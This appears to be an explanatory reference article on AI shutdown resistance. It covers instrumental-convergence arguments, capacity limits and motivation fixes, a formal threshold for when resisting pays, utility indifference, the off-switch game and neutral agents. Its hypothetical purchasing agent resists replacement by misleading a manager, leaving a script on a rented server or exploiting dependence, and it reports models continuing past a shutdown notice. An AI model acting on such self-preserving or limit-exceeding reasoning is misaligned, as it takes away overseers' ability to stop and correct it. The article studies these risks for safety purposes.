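# Capacity limits and motivation fixes as ways to prevent AI shutdown resistance

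## Shutdown resistance and two ways to prevent it

Shutdown resistance is behaviour by an AI agent that delays, evades or defeats an authorised order to stop, pause, make way for a replacement or accept changes to its own program. These orders are all called interruptions. The definition applies whatever the agent's reason for resisting. An agent that carries on because it misread the order is resisting shutdown, and so is one that has worked out a plan to stay running, though the two problems need different fixes.

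An AI agent is a system that picks actions in pursuit of a goal and carries them out, with little or no human approval for each step. A system that drafts a purchase order, sends it, pays the invoice and chases the late delivery is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts the order is not. In his 2025 essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a stricter definition, meant to pick out the agents that could be dangerous. Such an agent searches over plans and compares them, its plans drive its behaviour, and it sticks to a plan long enough to finish it. It also cares about results in the world over some stretch of time, by default more than about a month. Carlsmith expects developers to build in most of these traits anyway, because a good automated employee would need them.

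Suppose a company has let an agent run its purchasing for six months. The agent has logins to the ordering system and a budget it can spend without asking. It has learned which suppliers deliver late and which give a discount for early payment. The company then buys a newer model and tells the old agent to stop so the new one can take over. Unlike ordinary purchasing software, the agent might understand that it is being replaced and have a way to act on that.

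### Why an unfinished goal is a reason to keep running

The classic example of shutdown resistance is a chess robot. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that a robot built to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and seek resources with no regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro (2009) explained the resistance to shutdown in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference presentation of the paper. A robot that is switched off plays no more chess. If the robot ranks outcomes by how much chess it plays, its own shutdown ranks very low, so it will pick actions that make shutdown less likely even if it has no fear of death.

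Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made the point more generally and carefully. An agent with a goal for the future can often do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has an instrumental reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. Bostrom calls the wider pattern instrumental convergence. The same intermediate goals are useful for very different final goals, so an observer can predict some of what a capable agent will attempt while knowing almost nothing about its final goal. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", which Bostrom finds misleading because the word suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reason to fill out their tax returns, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

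The strength of the reason to resist depends largely on the kind of interruption. Suppose the purchasing agent's goal is to keep the warehouses stocked cheaply. If it were ordered to stop for good and nobody took over, the shelves would empty, so the goal gives it a strong reason to resist. An hour's pause would do almost no harm to that goal. If a newer model will replace the agent and pursue the same goal better, the goal is a reason to hand over promptly.

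Bostrom allows for this. Software agents can copy themselves or move between machines, so keeping one particular copy running need not matter much to them. It matters more that something with the same final goal keeps working, and he regards the resulting reason to prevent changes to one's final goals as in a sense more fundamental than survival. There are exceptions; for example, an agent might rewrite its own goals so that trading partners can trust it to keep a bargain. The purchasing agent's reason to resist therefore returns if the company gives the successor a different brief, such as favouring local suppliers whatever the price. This would be as bad for the old agent's goal as leaving the old agent running and changing its goal.

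Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, remarked that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the chess argument while very smart people kept disputing it. Some objections to it do have substance. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* objects that the argument treats machines too much like evolved organisms, when properly designed AI systems have conditional goals that people control from outside. The comparison to organisms doesn't apply to Bostrom's version of the argument, which doesn't assume a survival instinct. The point about conditional goals is stronger, because an agent whose goal is to buy stock until a manager says stop loses nothing by stopping when told. But somebody has to build in that condition and check that the agent learned it, and Omohundro's claim was always about agents for which nobody had taken such precautions.

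*AI prediction case study 5* criticises Omohundro's argument for lacking evidence. Many people have no wish to improve themselves in the sense he meant, so his argument requires either that machines differ from those people or that there is reason to think the same people would acquire the drive if made superintelligent. The case study grants that this is plausible but finds no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper. This criticism concerns self-improvement, but the argument about shutdown has a similar gap because it too was derived from an idealised agent rather than from observations of a real one.

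An agent can also have a reason to resist shutdown and still decide not to. Carlsmith complains that writers on AI risk, including his earlier self, have tended to describe instrumental convergence too vaguely and to overlook the agent's other motives, its odds of success and what it gains by behaving. For example, an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might find extra computing power helpful but have no time to steal any. The argument therefore supports the fairly modest claim that long-term goals give an agent an incentive to resist unless someone has removed it by design, and that the danger depends on how this incentive combines with the agent's ability to succeed.

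### Skills, access and dependence

Capacity to resist is the chance that an agent would defeat an interruption if it tried. It depends on both the agent and where it is deployed, so the same model can have a lot of capacity in one company and almost none in another. This capacity has three parts.

Skills are what the model itself can do. For example, the purchasing agent might be able to find an account in the company's permission settings that administrators forgot to close, or write the finance director an unusually persuasive email in favour of delay.

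Access is the set of credentials, tools, money, computing power and communication channels that the agent can use. This agent has logins, a budget and a way to contact every supplier. It could use them to rent a server and leave a script there that keeps placing orders after the company has shut down the main program.

Dependence is the harm that people or systems would suffer if the agent stopped. After six months, perhaps nobody on the staff remembers the reorder schedule, and a botched handover would leave the factory out of parts within a week. An agent can use this without breaking into anything, by truthfully reporting that the change will halt production in the busiest month of the year. A sensible manager may then postpone it.

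These parts interact. Even superb hacking skills add little if an agent has no network connection or already has the administrator's password. Access and dependence can also grow while an agent stays in the same role, even if the underlying model never changes.

People most easily forget that they may depend on the systems they would have to shut down to stop an AI. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's later book, the science writer Brian Clegg doubted that switching off an AI should be so hard. He suggested that, if necessary, people could shut down the power station that supplies it. That's fair as a matter of engineering, but a power station also supplies homes and hospitals, so the people in charge might well hesitate, which would give a resisting agent enough time to avoid being shut down.

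### Limiting what an agent can do, changing what it wants

One way to prevent shutdown resistance is a capacity limit, which lowers an agent's chance of defeating an interruption without relying on what the agent wants. Suppose the purchasing agent's login expires every Friday unless a manager renews it. If the company orders the agent to stop on Wednesday and the agent ignores the order, its login still expires on Friday, however strongly its goal favours continuing.

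The other way is a motivation fix, which changes the agent's goals or dispositions so that it does not try to resist shutdown. For example, the developer might train the model on many simulated handovers, rewarding it for stopping cleanly on an authorised order and penalising it for stalling.

A developer who takes this route could aim for an aligned agent or a corrigible one. An aligned agent has goals and dispositions that lead it to act as its legitimate overseers intend, so it stops because they intend it to. A corrigible agent is disposed to accept correction and shutdown even when resisting would serve its other goals. An agent can be corrigible without being aligned. For example, the purchasing agent might save money by squeezing small suppliers in ways that would appal the company, but still stop as soon as a manager tells it to.

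Both ideas are old. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro considered keeping an AI from modifying itself with operating-system barriers around its code (a capacity limit) or a built-in revulsion against self-modification (a motivation fix). He thought neither would work, because a sufficiently intelligent system would treat them as problems to solve, perhaps by building a second agent to do what it could not do itself. He had very powerful systems in mind, and his argument is much less convincing for weaker ones, such as a purchasing agent with an expired login.

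The best-known version of this distinction is in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He treated the matter as a principal-agent problem, like the problem of getting an employee to do what the employer wants, with an AI as the employee. He proposed two solutions, capability control, which restricts what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6*, explains capability control as limiting the AI so that it cannot threaten people "whatever its motivations might be". The main attraction of capacity limits is likewise that they do not depend on the AI's motives.

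*Superintelligence 13* summarises Bostrom's four kinds of capability control. Boxing reduces contact between the AI and the outside world. Stunting limits its faculties or its information. Tripwires are tests that the AI doesn't know about, which shut it down if it crosses some boundary. Incentive methods arrange its environment so that cooperating is in its interest. For motivation fixes, EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists direct specification (writing in the rules or goals), domesticity (keeping the goals small in scope), indirect normativity (pointing the AI at a process for working out what to value) and augmentation (starting with a mind whose motives are decent and making it more capable).

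Carlsmith makes much the same distinction in his 2025 essays, between what he calls option control and motivation control. The terms come from an earlier series of posts, including one called *Option control*. He thinks writers on alignment have concentrated on two extremes, either an AI that people could trust with any amount of power or safeguards that hold against the worst possible motives. He emphasizes the middle ground, much as societies deal with crime both by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with.

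Neither Bostrom's capability control nor Carlsmith's option control is quite the same thing as a capacity limit. Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, divides option control in two. Part of it restricts "rogue" options, by closing off the ways an AI could gain power against its developers' wishes or making them less likely to work. The rest shapes incentives by other means, chiefly by rewarding the AI for cooperation. A reward leaves the agent as able to resist as it was before, and it only works on an agent that wants what is on offer. It doesn't alter the agent's goals either, so it falls outside both strategies. Applied to the purchasing agent, the vocabularies line up roughly like this:

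| Measure | Bostrom's term | Carlsmith's term | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login that expires weekly | Capability control (closest to boxing) | Option control, through the environment | Capacity limit |
| Removing the model's hacking skills | Capability control (stunting) | Option control, through capabilities | Capacity limit |
| Offering the agent something it values for a clean handover | Capability control (incentive method) | Option control, by rewarding cooperation | Neither |
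| Training it to accept shutdown | Motivation selection | Motivation control | Motivation fix |

### Limits on the model and limits on its surroundings

The expiring login and the missing hacking skills are both capacity limits, but the login is part of the AI's environment, while the missing skills are a limit on its capabilities. Carlsmith describes an AI's options as coming from both. A developer can work on capabilities by choosing which skills to train, or by "unlearning", a family of techniques for removing knowledge from a model. The environment is everything around the model, including oversight, which he compares to the guards in a prison, and fixed barriers, like the bars. For the purchasing agent, a clerk who reviews large payments is a guard, and a spending cap that the bank enforces is a bar.

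Who can limit an agent's capacity to resist shutdown depends on whether the limit applies to its skills or its surroundings. A company that rents its model from a developer usually can't retrain it and has to rely on logins, caps and reviews. The developer can remove a skill from every copy at once, but customers are paying for some of the skills that would help an agent resist. An agent that haggles well with suppliers can probably also argue well for being kept running. Limiting an agent's surroundings involves a similar tradeoff, since a purchasing agent with no login and no budget would be very easy to stop but couldn't buy anything.

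Carlsmith thinks both kinds of limit are promising for weaker systems. He notes that limiting a superintelligence's skills can only help so much, because a superintelligence is by definition vastly better than people at every cognitive task. Limits on its environment could in principle still contain it, but he expects that people would need superhuman help to build them, because it might use strategies that no human could foresee or recognise in progress.

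Under the AI control agenda, a research programme at the safety organisation Redwood Research, developers should be safe even if their models are misaligned and try to subvert the safeguards. Carlsmith places it at the far end of option control because the protection must work however bad a model's motives are.

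## How incentive and ability together set the risk

To defeat an interruption, an agent has to try, and the attempt has to work. Write q for the chance that the agent tries when the order comes, and p for the chance that it succeeds if it tries, which is its capacity to resist. Then:

chance of a defeated interruption = q × p

If there is a one in five chance that the purchasing agent would resist its replacement, and a one in two chance that its resistance would succeed, there is a one in ten chance that the company's order to replace it fails. This holds only if "resisting" includes any behaviour that interferes with the order, even by an agent that simply misread it.

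An interruption can also fail when the agent does not resist. Carlsmith mentions monitoring that flags a problem at night when the person who has to approve a response won't be in until morning. He also imagines operators who could freeze an AI that is fighting a war, but the enemy would then invade. A motivation fix does not help in these cases. A capacity limit sometimes does, since a login that expires by itself also stops an agent that never received the order. Such failures can easily outnumber those caused by resistance. If q is 1% and p is 50%, resistance defeats one order in 200, and a stop message that gets lost 2% of the time causes four times as many failures.

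### What an agent stands to gain and lose

Skills, access and dependence determine p. Carlsmith's 2025 essays offer a framework for q and illustrate it with an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a roughly even chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have to leave her old life and live abroad under a false name.

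Apart from the odds, Carlsmith names four things that affect her choice. Ambition is how much she wants the money, given that she would be spending it on the run. Inhibition is how much she minds the lying and stealing involved. Failure aversion is how much she wants to avoid a failed attempt, especially one that gets her caught. Satisfaction is how happy she would be to leave the money alone and carry on with her job.

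Carlsmith wrote this mainly about AIs that might seize power on a large scale, but an earlier 2024 version, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, includes interference with shutdown among its milder cases. For the purchasing agent, success means still running the ordering system after the handover date, which it might attempt by sending the finance director a misleading email. If the attempt fails, the company cuts the agent off at once and perhaps cancels the orders the agent had placed to protect itself. If the agent complies, its successor takes over with good notes and the warehouses stay more or less stocked.

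### The resistance threshold

Carlsmith sets out his framework in words and diagrams. The inequality below is this reference's own formalisation of it, and a cruder one. Let S be the value the agent puts on success, F how bad it finds a failed attempt, I how much it minds the means, and N the value it puts on complying. The agent resists if:

pS − (1 − p)F − I > N

Solving for p gives the resistance threshold, the chance of success above which resisting is worthwhile by the agent's own values:

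p* = (N + F + I) / (S + F)

Let N be 0, so that the other values are measured relative to complying, and let F be 40 and I be 10. Suppose first that the successor will pursue almost the same goal. The old agent then gains little by staying, so S is only 10 and the threshold is 50/50, or 1. Even certain success would only offset the agent's dislike of the means, so the agent never resists.

Now suppose the successor has a very different brief, so that much more of the payoff depends on the old agent continuing. If S rises to 90 while the agent's scruples and aversion to failure stay the same, the threshold drops to 50/130, and the agent will resist if its chance of success is above about 0.38. An agent with no scruples and nothing to lose by failing (F and I both 0) will resist at any chance above zero, provided it has something to gain.

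The exact figures depend on some debatable choices. The inequality subtracts I whether or not the attempt succeeds, because an agent that lies and gets caught has still lied. Carlsmith's 2024 version subtracts it only if the attempt succeeds, which would lower the second threshold to 0.33 and leave the first at 1. He also doesn't assume that an AI strictly maximises expected value, only that it gives more weight to likelier outcomes. These figures are therefore too uncertain to give a real agent's precise threshold, and the safer conclusion is that a bigger prize lowers the threshold and stronger scruples raise it.

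A similar calculation appears in the theory of nuclear deterrence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a condition for a state to be indifferent about launching a first strike, based on a prize for success, a penalty for failure and a fixed cost, and solves it for the size of the prize. Doing the same for an agent resisting shutdown shows how quickly the prize it needs grows as its odds worsen. If the penalty for failure (F) is 40 and the fixed cost (I) is 10, an agent with an even chance of success needs a prize above 60 for resisting to be worthwhile. An agent with a one in ten chance needs a prize above 460.

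### Two formal models that leave terms out

Some formal arguments predict resistance much more readily than this, largely because they leave out one or more of these terms. In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press, even if trying only slightly lowers the chance of one.

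Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that the theorem assumes the agent cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself, which in the terms used here means I is zero. He argues that this assumption becomes implausible once somebody has asked the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something it found on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI agent that receives an emphatic request to shut down should suspect that carrying on will end badly, which lowers S. If it cares about people's wishes, it will also mind defying them, which raises I.

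That is a good reply if the agents care at least a little about what people want. Thorstad accepts that someone could defend the argument for resistance by assuming agents that don't care, and he asks for evidence that such agents are likely. But a company that can't tell which sort of agent it has doesn't know whether I is large or zero, and it has to plan for both.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that receives a steady reward at each step and faces a fixed chance per step that people will shut it down. The AI can instead accept a one-off loss to seize permanent control, and Saklakov assumes for simplicity that this always works. Suppose the chance of shutdown is 1% per step and the AI values each step's reward 1% less than the one before. Cooperating is then worth about 50 steps' reward, and permanent control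 is worth about 99 before subtracting the loss, so the AI will seize control if the loss is below roughly 49 steps' reward.

Suppose instead that the AI has only an even chance of winning and that people shut it down immediately if it loses. Even with no losses from the fighting itself, confrontation would then be worth 49.5, slightly less than cooperating, so the AI would cooperate. Saklakov concludes that a sufficiently capable and far-sighted AI will choose confrontation by default unless strong alignment or institutional measures prevent it. That conclusion depends heavily on "sufficiently capable" meaning nearly sure to win.

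### Deterring an attempt and defeating it

A capacity limit lowers p. In the product q × p it might seem to affect only one of the two factors, but a calculating agent tries only when its chance of success is above its threshold, so q depends on p as well. Suppose the company shortens the life of its logins, which cuts the agent's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3, and that the agent knows this. The effect depends on the agent's threshold:

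| Agent | Threshold | Chance of a defeated interruption at p = 0.6 | At p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little to gain (S = 10) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Much to gain (S = 90) | 0.38 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Much to gain, no scruples, nothing to lose (S = 90, F = I = 0) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The shorter logins deter the agent with a threshold of 0.38. The agent with a threshold of zero still tries to resist but fails more often. If the company thinks it is equally likely to have any of the three agents, q, the chance of an attempt, falls from two thirds to one third, and the overall risk falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Treating q as fixed would predict a fall only to 0.2.

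As p falls, deterrence tends to increase in jumps. Cutting p from 0.9 to 0.5 would make many attempts fail, but it wouldn't deter any of these agents from trying. Carlsmith makes the general point that incomplete limits can still be useful, because making it harder for a superintelligence to go rogue can change whether it chooses to, even if people can't block every route.

The link between q and p can also make a company underestimate its risk. Suppose that in nine weeks out of ten the purchasing agent has a 0.1 chance of defeating an order to stop, but in the tenth the only manager who understands the permission settings is away and the chance is 0.7. The order is equally likely to come in any week. An agent with a threshold of 0.38 resists only in the tenth week, so q is 0.1. The average p is 0.16, and multiplying the two averages gives a risk of 1.6%. The real risk is 7%, because the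 agent tries only when its chance of success is 0.7. The p in the identity has to be the chance of success when the agent would try.

A limit deters an agent only if the agent knows about it or suspects it. Keeping the limit secret may make an attempt easier to defeat, since the agent can't plan around a check it doesn't know about. The company also learns from a defeated attempt that the agent was willing to resist. But a deterred agent can look just like one that is happy to stop, and it may start resisting when its chances improve.

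Carlsmith uses "deterring" differently, to mean making failure worse for the AI, which would raise F. He is very wary of this because AIs may be the kind of beings that people can wrong, and because he thinks threats between powerful agents are among the worst ways the future could go. Lowering p can discourage an attempt without threatening the AI.

### The agent's estimate of its own chances

An agent decides whether to try based on its own estimate of p, which can be far from its real chance of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered language models nine contracts in sequence for small programming jobs. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it didn't, and it could decline at no cost. In the notation used here, S and F are both 1 while I and N are 0, so a model aiming only to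 make money should accept whenever it estimates its chance of success at above one half.

The researchers chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. Every model overestimated its chances and was still overconfident by the ninth contract. But given their estimates, the models chose roughly rationally, with some extra caution about losing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much pickier after a few failures and started making money. GPT-4.1 kept taking nearly as many contracts and roughly broke even.

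Overconfidence persists in newer models. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of completing command-line tasks before starting them. All of them overestimated their chances, by 13 to 41 percentage points, and the gaps were slightly wider on the harder of the two task sets. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the smaller models, was the most overconfident, and GLM-5.2 was the least.

Neither set of tests involved shutdown, so it's unknown whether models would misjudge their odds of defeating an interruption by a similar amount. If they did, deterrence would be less reliable than the table suggests. If the agent with a threshold of 0.38 has a real chance of 0.25 but believes it is 0.45, it will try, and fail three times out of four. A better-informed agent would have complied, so the error exposes the company to a 25% risk, though it also gives the company a good chance of catching the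 agent in the act. Barkan and colleagues think poor self-knowledge limits the danger from several kinds of misalignment for now, because it leads models into bad decisions, but they warn that self-knowledge could improve quickly. Better estimates would make agents easier to deter with real limits, but the attempts that remained would succeed more often.

### Agents that do not calculate

This assumes an agent that weighs its options, and many agents may not. Carlsmith notes that a language model might write a decent business plan without choosing its words by predicting their consequences. An agent may also overlook an option it would have liked, which he compares to a guiltless sociopath who has never thought of robbing an elderly neighbour. Such an agent might not resist shutdown even if it would probably succeed, but relying on that means counting on it to keep overlooking the option.

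Lowering the chance of success doesn't deter an agent that resists shutdown out of habit. Suppose the purchasing agent has learned to restart its morning order routine after every crash, and it treats the company's stop order as another crash. It restarts without estimating its chance of success, but an expired login will still prevent it from ordering anything. For an agent like this, q stays fixed as p falls, so the risk falls only in proportion to p.

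Thorstad reads one well-known shutdown experiment in a similar way. Several models kept solving maths problems after a notice that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. He finds this unsurprising, because they had a task to finish and nothing to indicate that the shutdown would do more than interrupt it. In a follow-up, clearer instructions stopped the behaviour in the three models tested. If a model continues because it interprets its instructions as telling it to, clarifying them is a much simpler remedy than a stronger limit.

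Training can also produce behaviour that looks calculated. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article about interrupting AI agents, cites a 2016 argument that a learning system may come to disable its red button if people keep interrupting it. The system needn't work out that the button is a threat. If it occasionally disables the button during training and gets more reward as a result, the behaviour becomes more common. If a limit blocked every such attempt in training, there would presumably be nothing to reinforce. So p may affect q even for agents that never estimate their chances, but the relevant p is the one they faced in training.

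### When success is nearly certain

As p approaches 1, the failure term approaches zero. For the agent with much to gain, F contributes only 0.4 at a 99% chance of success, compared with a prize of 90. Carlsmith uses this to explain, in part, why classic arguments about AI risk seldom discuss an AI's fear of failure. They assume a superintelligence that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. The rest of the explanation concerns inhibitions, which matter less when there are many routes to success, because an AI that won't lie can look for a route that involves no lying.

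The purchasing agent could do this on a small scale. Suppose it objects to deceiving anyone but can keep its job by truthfully reporting that the handover will halt production. Then I falls from 10 to 0. Even when it has little to gain from staying (S = 10), its threshold falls from 1 to 0.8, so an agent that would never have resisted now resists when it is confident enough.

Carlsmith treats easy success and a wide choice of routes as separate conditions, although he expects them to often go together. An agent whose only method is nearly certain to work may still hold back if it finds that method repugnant. He also thinks developers with good control over an agent's inhibitions could block most routes by adding aversions to manipulation, hacking, and anything people wouldn't approve of locally.

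Some of the stranger examples rely heavily on the assumption that a takeover would easily succeed. Bostrom imagined an AI told to make at least one paperclip, which takes over the world to make extra sure it has succeeded. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that even a 1% chance of losing the paperclip in a failed takeover would make this plan less appealing. The AI would be risking nearly everything it wanted for a tiny gain in certainty.

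Even an AI that is certain to succeed gains from resisting only if the prize is worth more than complying. In a comment on the 2024 version, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that a takeover could be easy for an AI and still not be worthwhile, because an AI that wants resources could earn them lawfully by selling its labour, without the waste of fighting. His argument concerns AIs seizing power by force, but N matters in the same way when an AI faces shutdown. The purchasing agent can ask for another month to finish the handover, and if the company usually grants reasonable requests, the agent may have little to gain by resisting even when it's sure it would win.

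## What a motivation fix changes in an agent

A capacity limit lowers p, the agent's chance of successfully resisting shutdown. A motivation fix doesn't change p but changes how the agent weighs the results, so that it doesn't resist even when it would succeed. Most such proposals aim at corrigibility, which Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Corrigibility*.

Under their standard, as Thorstad lists its conditions, a corrigible agent stops on request, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as the system changes. A purchasing agent that always stops when a manager tells it to, but leaves a broken stop button unrepaired for a month, would not meet the standard.

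### Making the agent indifferent to the button

Stuart Armstrong proposed one of the earliest fixes, utility indifference, in 2010. When people shut the agent down, its reward function gives it as much reward as it expected to earn by continuing to run. The agent receives nothing beyond this number, so the fix changes what the agent values, whereas a real payment for complying would give it something it already values.

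The purchasing agent with much to gain by staying (S = 90, F = 40, I = 10, N = 0) had a threshold of 0.38. If its reward function credits it with 90 for an authorised shutdown, N rises to 90 and the threshold to 140/130. That is above 1, so the agent wouldn't resist even if it were certain to succeed. If a failed attempt also ends in shutdown and earns the same credit, failure becomes less bad for the agent, but it still has nothing to gain by succeeding.

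To do this, the designer has to be able to edit the agent's reward and work out how much reward the agent expects, but doesn't have to know whether the agent's goal is good. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) present this as a strength of indifference methods in general, which work even when people don't fully understand what the agent's reward implies.

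The credit must be exactly 90 for the agent to want neither to prevent a shutdown nor to provoke one. If it were 85, the agent would gain 5 by preventing the shutdown, and if it were 95, the agent would gain 5 by provoking one. Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds a third aim, that the agent should want to preserve the switch even when it could rewrite itself without one, but the credit does nothing to achieve this.

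To see why, let b be the chance that the company presses the button. With a working button, the agent's expected payoff is 90b + 90(1 − b) = 90, the same as with a broken one. If maintaining the button reduces the payoff by 1, the agent gets 89 for maintaining it and 90 for not doing so. So the agent won't cut the button's wire or repair it. Similarly, if it writes a helper program to chase late deliveries, it has no reason to put effort into giving the helper a stop button.

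The designer also has to calculate the credit from the right moment. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version in which the credit equals what the AI expects once people can press the button. Suppose the purchasing agent expects 90 if it skips a review meeting and only 60 once it is in the meeting, where managers can stop it. A credit of 60 makes it indifferent to the button during the meeting, but it would still give up almost 30 to avoid attending. The paper suggests setting the credit at what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

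These failures don't depend on strange assumptions about AI. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* describes the results of Soares and colleagues as straightforward consequences of maximising expected utility. Those researchers studied several ways of building the reward and found some interesting, but *New paper* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their work, acknowledged that nobody had shown that any proposal met all their requirements.

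### Leaving the agent unsure what people want

An indifferent agent tolerates its off switch, but *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes an agent that would value having one. In its model, a robot considering an action can go ahead at once, switch itself off, or leave the decision to a person who can press its off switch. The robot is trying to maximise value for that person but isn't sure how much the action is worth to her.

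Call this worth U. If the robot goes ahead, it expects E[U], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. Without consulting her, then, it can do no better than the larger of the two, max(E[U], 0). Now suppose the person knows what the action is worth and always chooses correctly. She lets a good action proceed and stops a bad one, so deferring to her earns U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. The robot's gain from deferring is:

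incentive to defer = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a bulk order that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the company. Going ahead is worth 1 on average. Deferring to a manager is worth 5, because half the time she approves an order worth 10 and half the time she stops the agent and nothing is lost. The incentive to defer is therefore 4. The agent would give up nearly that much to keep its off switch working, while an indifferent agent would give up nothing.

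This fix changes S in the inequality for resistance. Before hearing from the manager, the agent expects going ahead to be worth 1. Once she presses the button, it infers that the order was bad, so succeeding in placing it anyway would be worth −8. Because S is now negative, resisting isn't worthwhile, however likely it is to succeed.

The incentive to defer shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If the agent is 99% sure that the order is good, going ahead is worth 9.82 and deferring is worth 9.9, a difference of 0.08. If it is completely sure, the difference is zero.

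Very little human error can outweigh an incentive that small. Suppose the manager makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the order is good or bad. At even odds, deferring is worth 5 − 9e, so the agent should defer if she errs less than about 44% of the time. But an agent that is 99% sure should defer only if she errs less than about 0.8% of the time, so it would override a manager who is right 99 times in 100.

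*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reports the same pattern from the original work, that a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off when it is too certain of what she wants and knows that she makes mistakes. A useful robot needs a careful balance of uncertainty. This balance is hard to maintain in an agent that learns on the job, because six months of watching which orders the company likes should make it more confident about what the company wants.

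The fix also depends on the agent already caring about what people want and being unsure only about the details. An agent whose goal is simply to keep the warehouses full learns from the button only that somebody is about to stop it, not whether full warehouses are good. Thorstad's argument about emphatic requests relies on the same reasoning and has the same limitation.

### Removing any preference for a longer run

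One of Elliott Thornley's three 2024 theorems is about agents that tamper with a shutdown button. The other two show why almost any useful agent would care about when people shut it down. For example, an agent that prefers to discover more facts could have a short run or a long one and find between zero and five facts in either, which makes 36 ways of pairing a short run with a long one. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, the agent can lack a preference in at most six of those pairs. If a short run with five facts is exactly as good to the agent as a long run with three, it must be worse than a long run with four.

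The third theorem concerns patience. Under similar assumptions, an agent that would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. An agent with enough foresight to be useful will therefore often give up something to influence when it stops. Exact indifference is fragile, because a single extra fact on one side is enough to give the agent a preference.

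These results assume, among other things, that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it either prefers one of two options or regards them as exactly equal. People's preferences are often incomplete. Somebody torn between nursing and carpentry will usually still be torn if the carpentry job pays £100 a year more, so she can't have thought the two jobs exactly equal. Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to similarly lack preferences between runs of different lengths. The agent can prefer one long run to another, or one short run to another, but it never prefers a long run to a short one or the reverse, however good or bad either becomes. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent up to shutdown.

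An agent with no preference between two options picks between them at random, so it might resist shutdown half the time if it could choose outright when it shuts down. Thornley argues that a deployed agent rarely has that choice and can usually only change the odds. He also assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Together with POST, this assumption implies a condition called neutrality, which means the agent never gives anything up merely to shift probability between earlier and later shutdown.

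His example is an agent that wants only paperclips. It can allow shutdown, or it can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on making an early shutdown less likely:

| Choice | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised its average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the choices one column at a time. Resisting leaves it one paperclip worse off in both columns, so it allows the shutdown.

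The inequality for resistance averages over outcomes, so it doesn't strictly describe such an agent. In the inequality's terms, the agent behaves roughly as if p were zero. Thornley compares it to someone who is certain that nothing can affect their chance of dying at any given moment. That person might still save for next year, but wouldn't spend any money on living longer.

### Objections to neutral agents

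Neutrality rules out only resistance that requires the agent to give something up. An agent might still build a factory on top of its shutdown button because that happened to be the cheapest site. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

Neutral agents can also be reckless. Suppose an agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and stealing will very probably lead people to shut it down before it can earn another $100. A neutral agent steals because it is a dollar ahead whether the shutdown comes early or late. Thornley replies that people can then turn it off and retrain it to dislike stealing. This is reasonable if the first theft is small, but much less so if the agent handles a company's whole purchasing budget.

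Thorstad objects that the fix hurts performance. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five, giving it time to collect more coins. An agent trained to be neutral presses the button only half the time, even if the longer game offers a thousand times as many coins. He compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will either go to jail or not, and that in both cases he'd prefer to have kept his money. The dodger has forgotten that paying affects whether he goes to jail. The stealing agent makes the same mistake, so Thorstad's objection and Thornley's own worry about recklessness have the same source.

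Thornley argues that the loss is smaller than this in practice, because a competent agent in the real world assigns some probability to every possible run length, whatever it does. He extends the neutrality condition so that such an agent still makes long-term investments. For example, it will pass up $1 today for $3 tomorrow if its designers have trained it to weigh early and late shutdowns suitably. It still won't make any effort to run longer, even by legitimate means that its owners would welcome.

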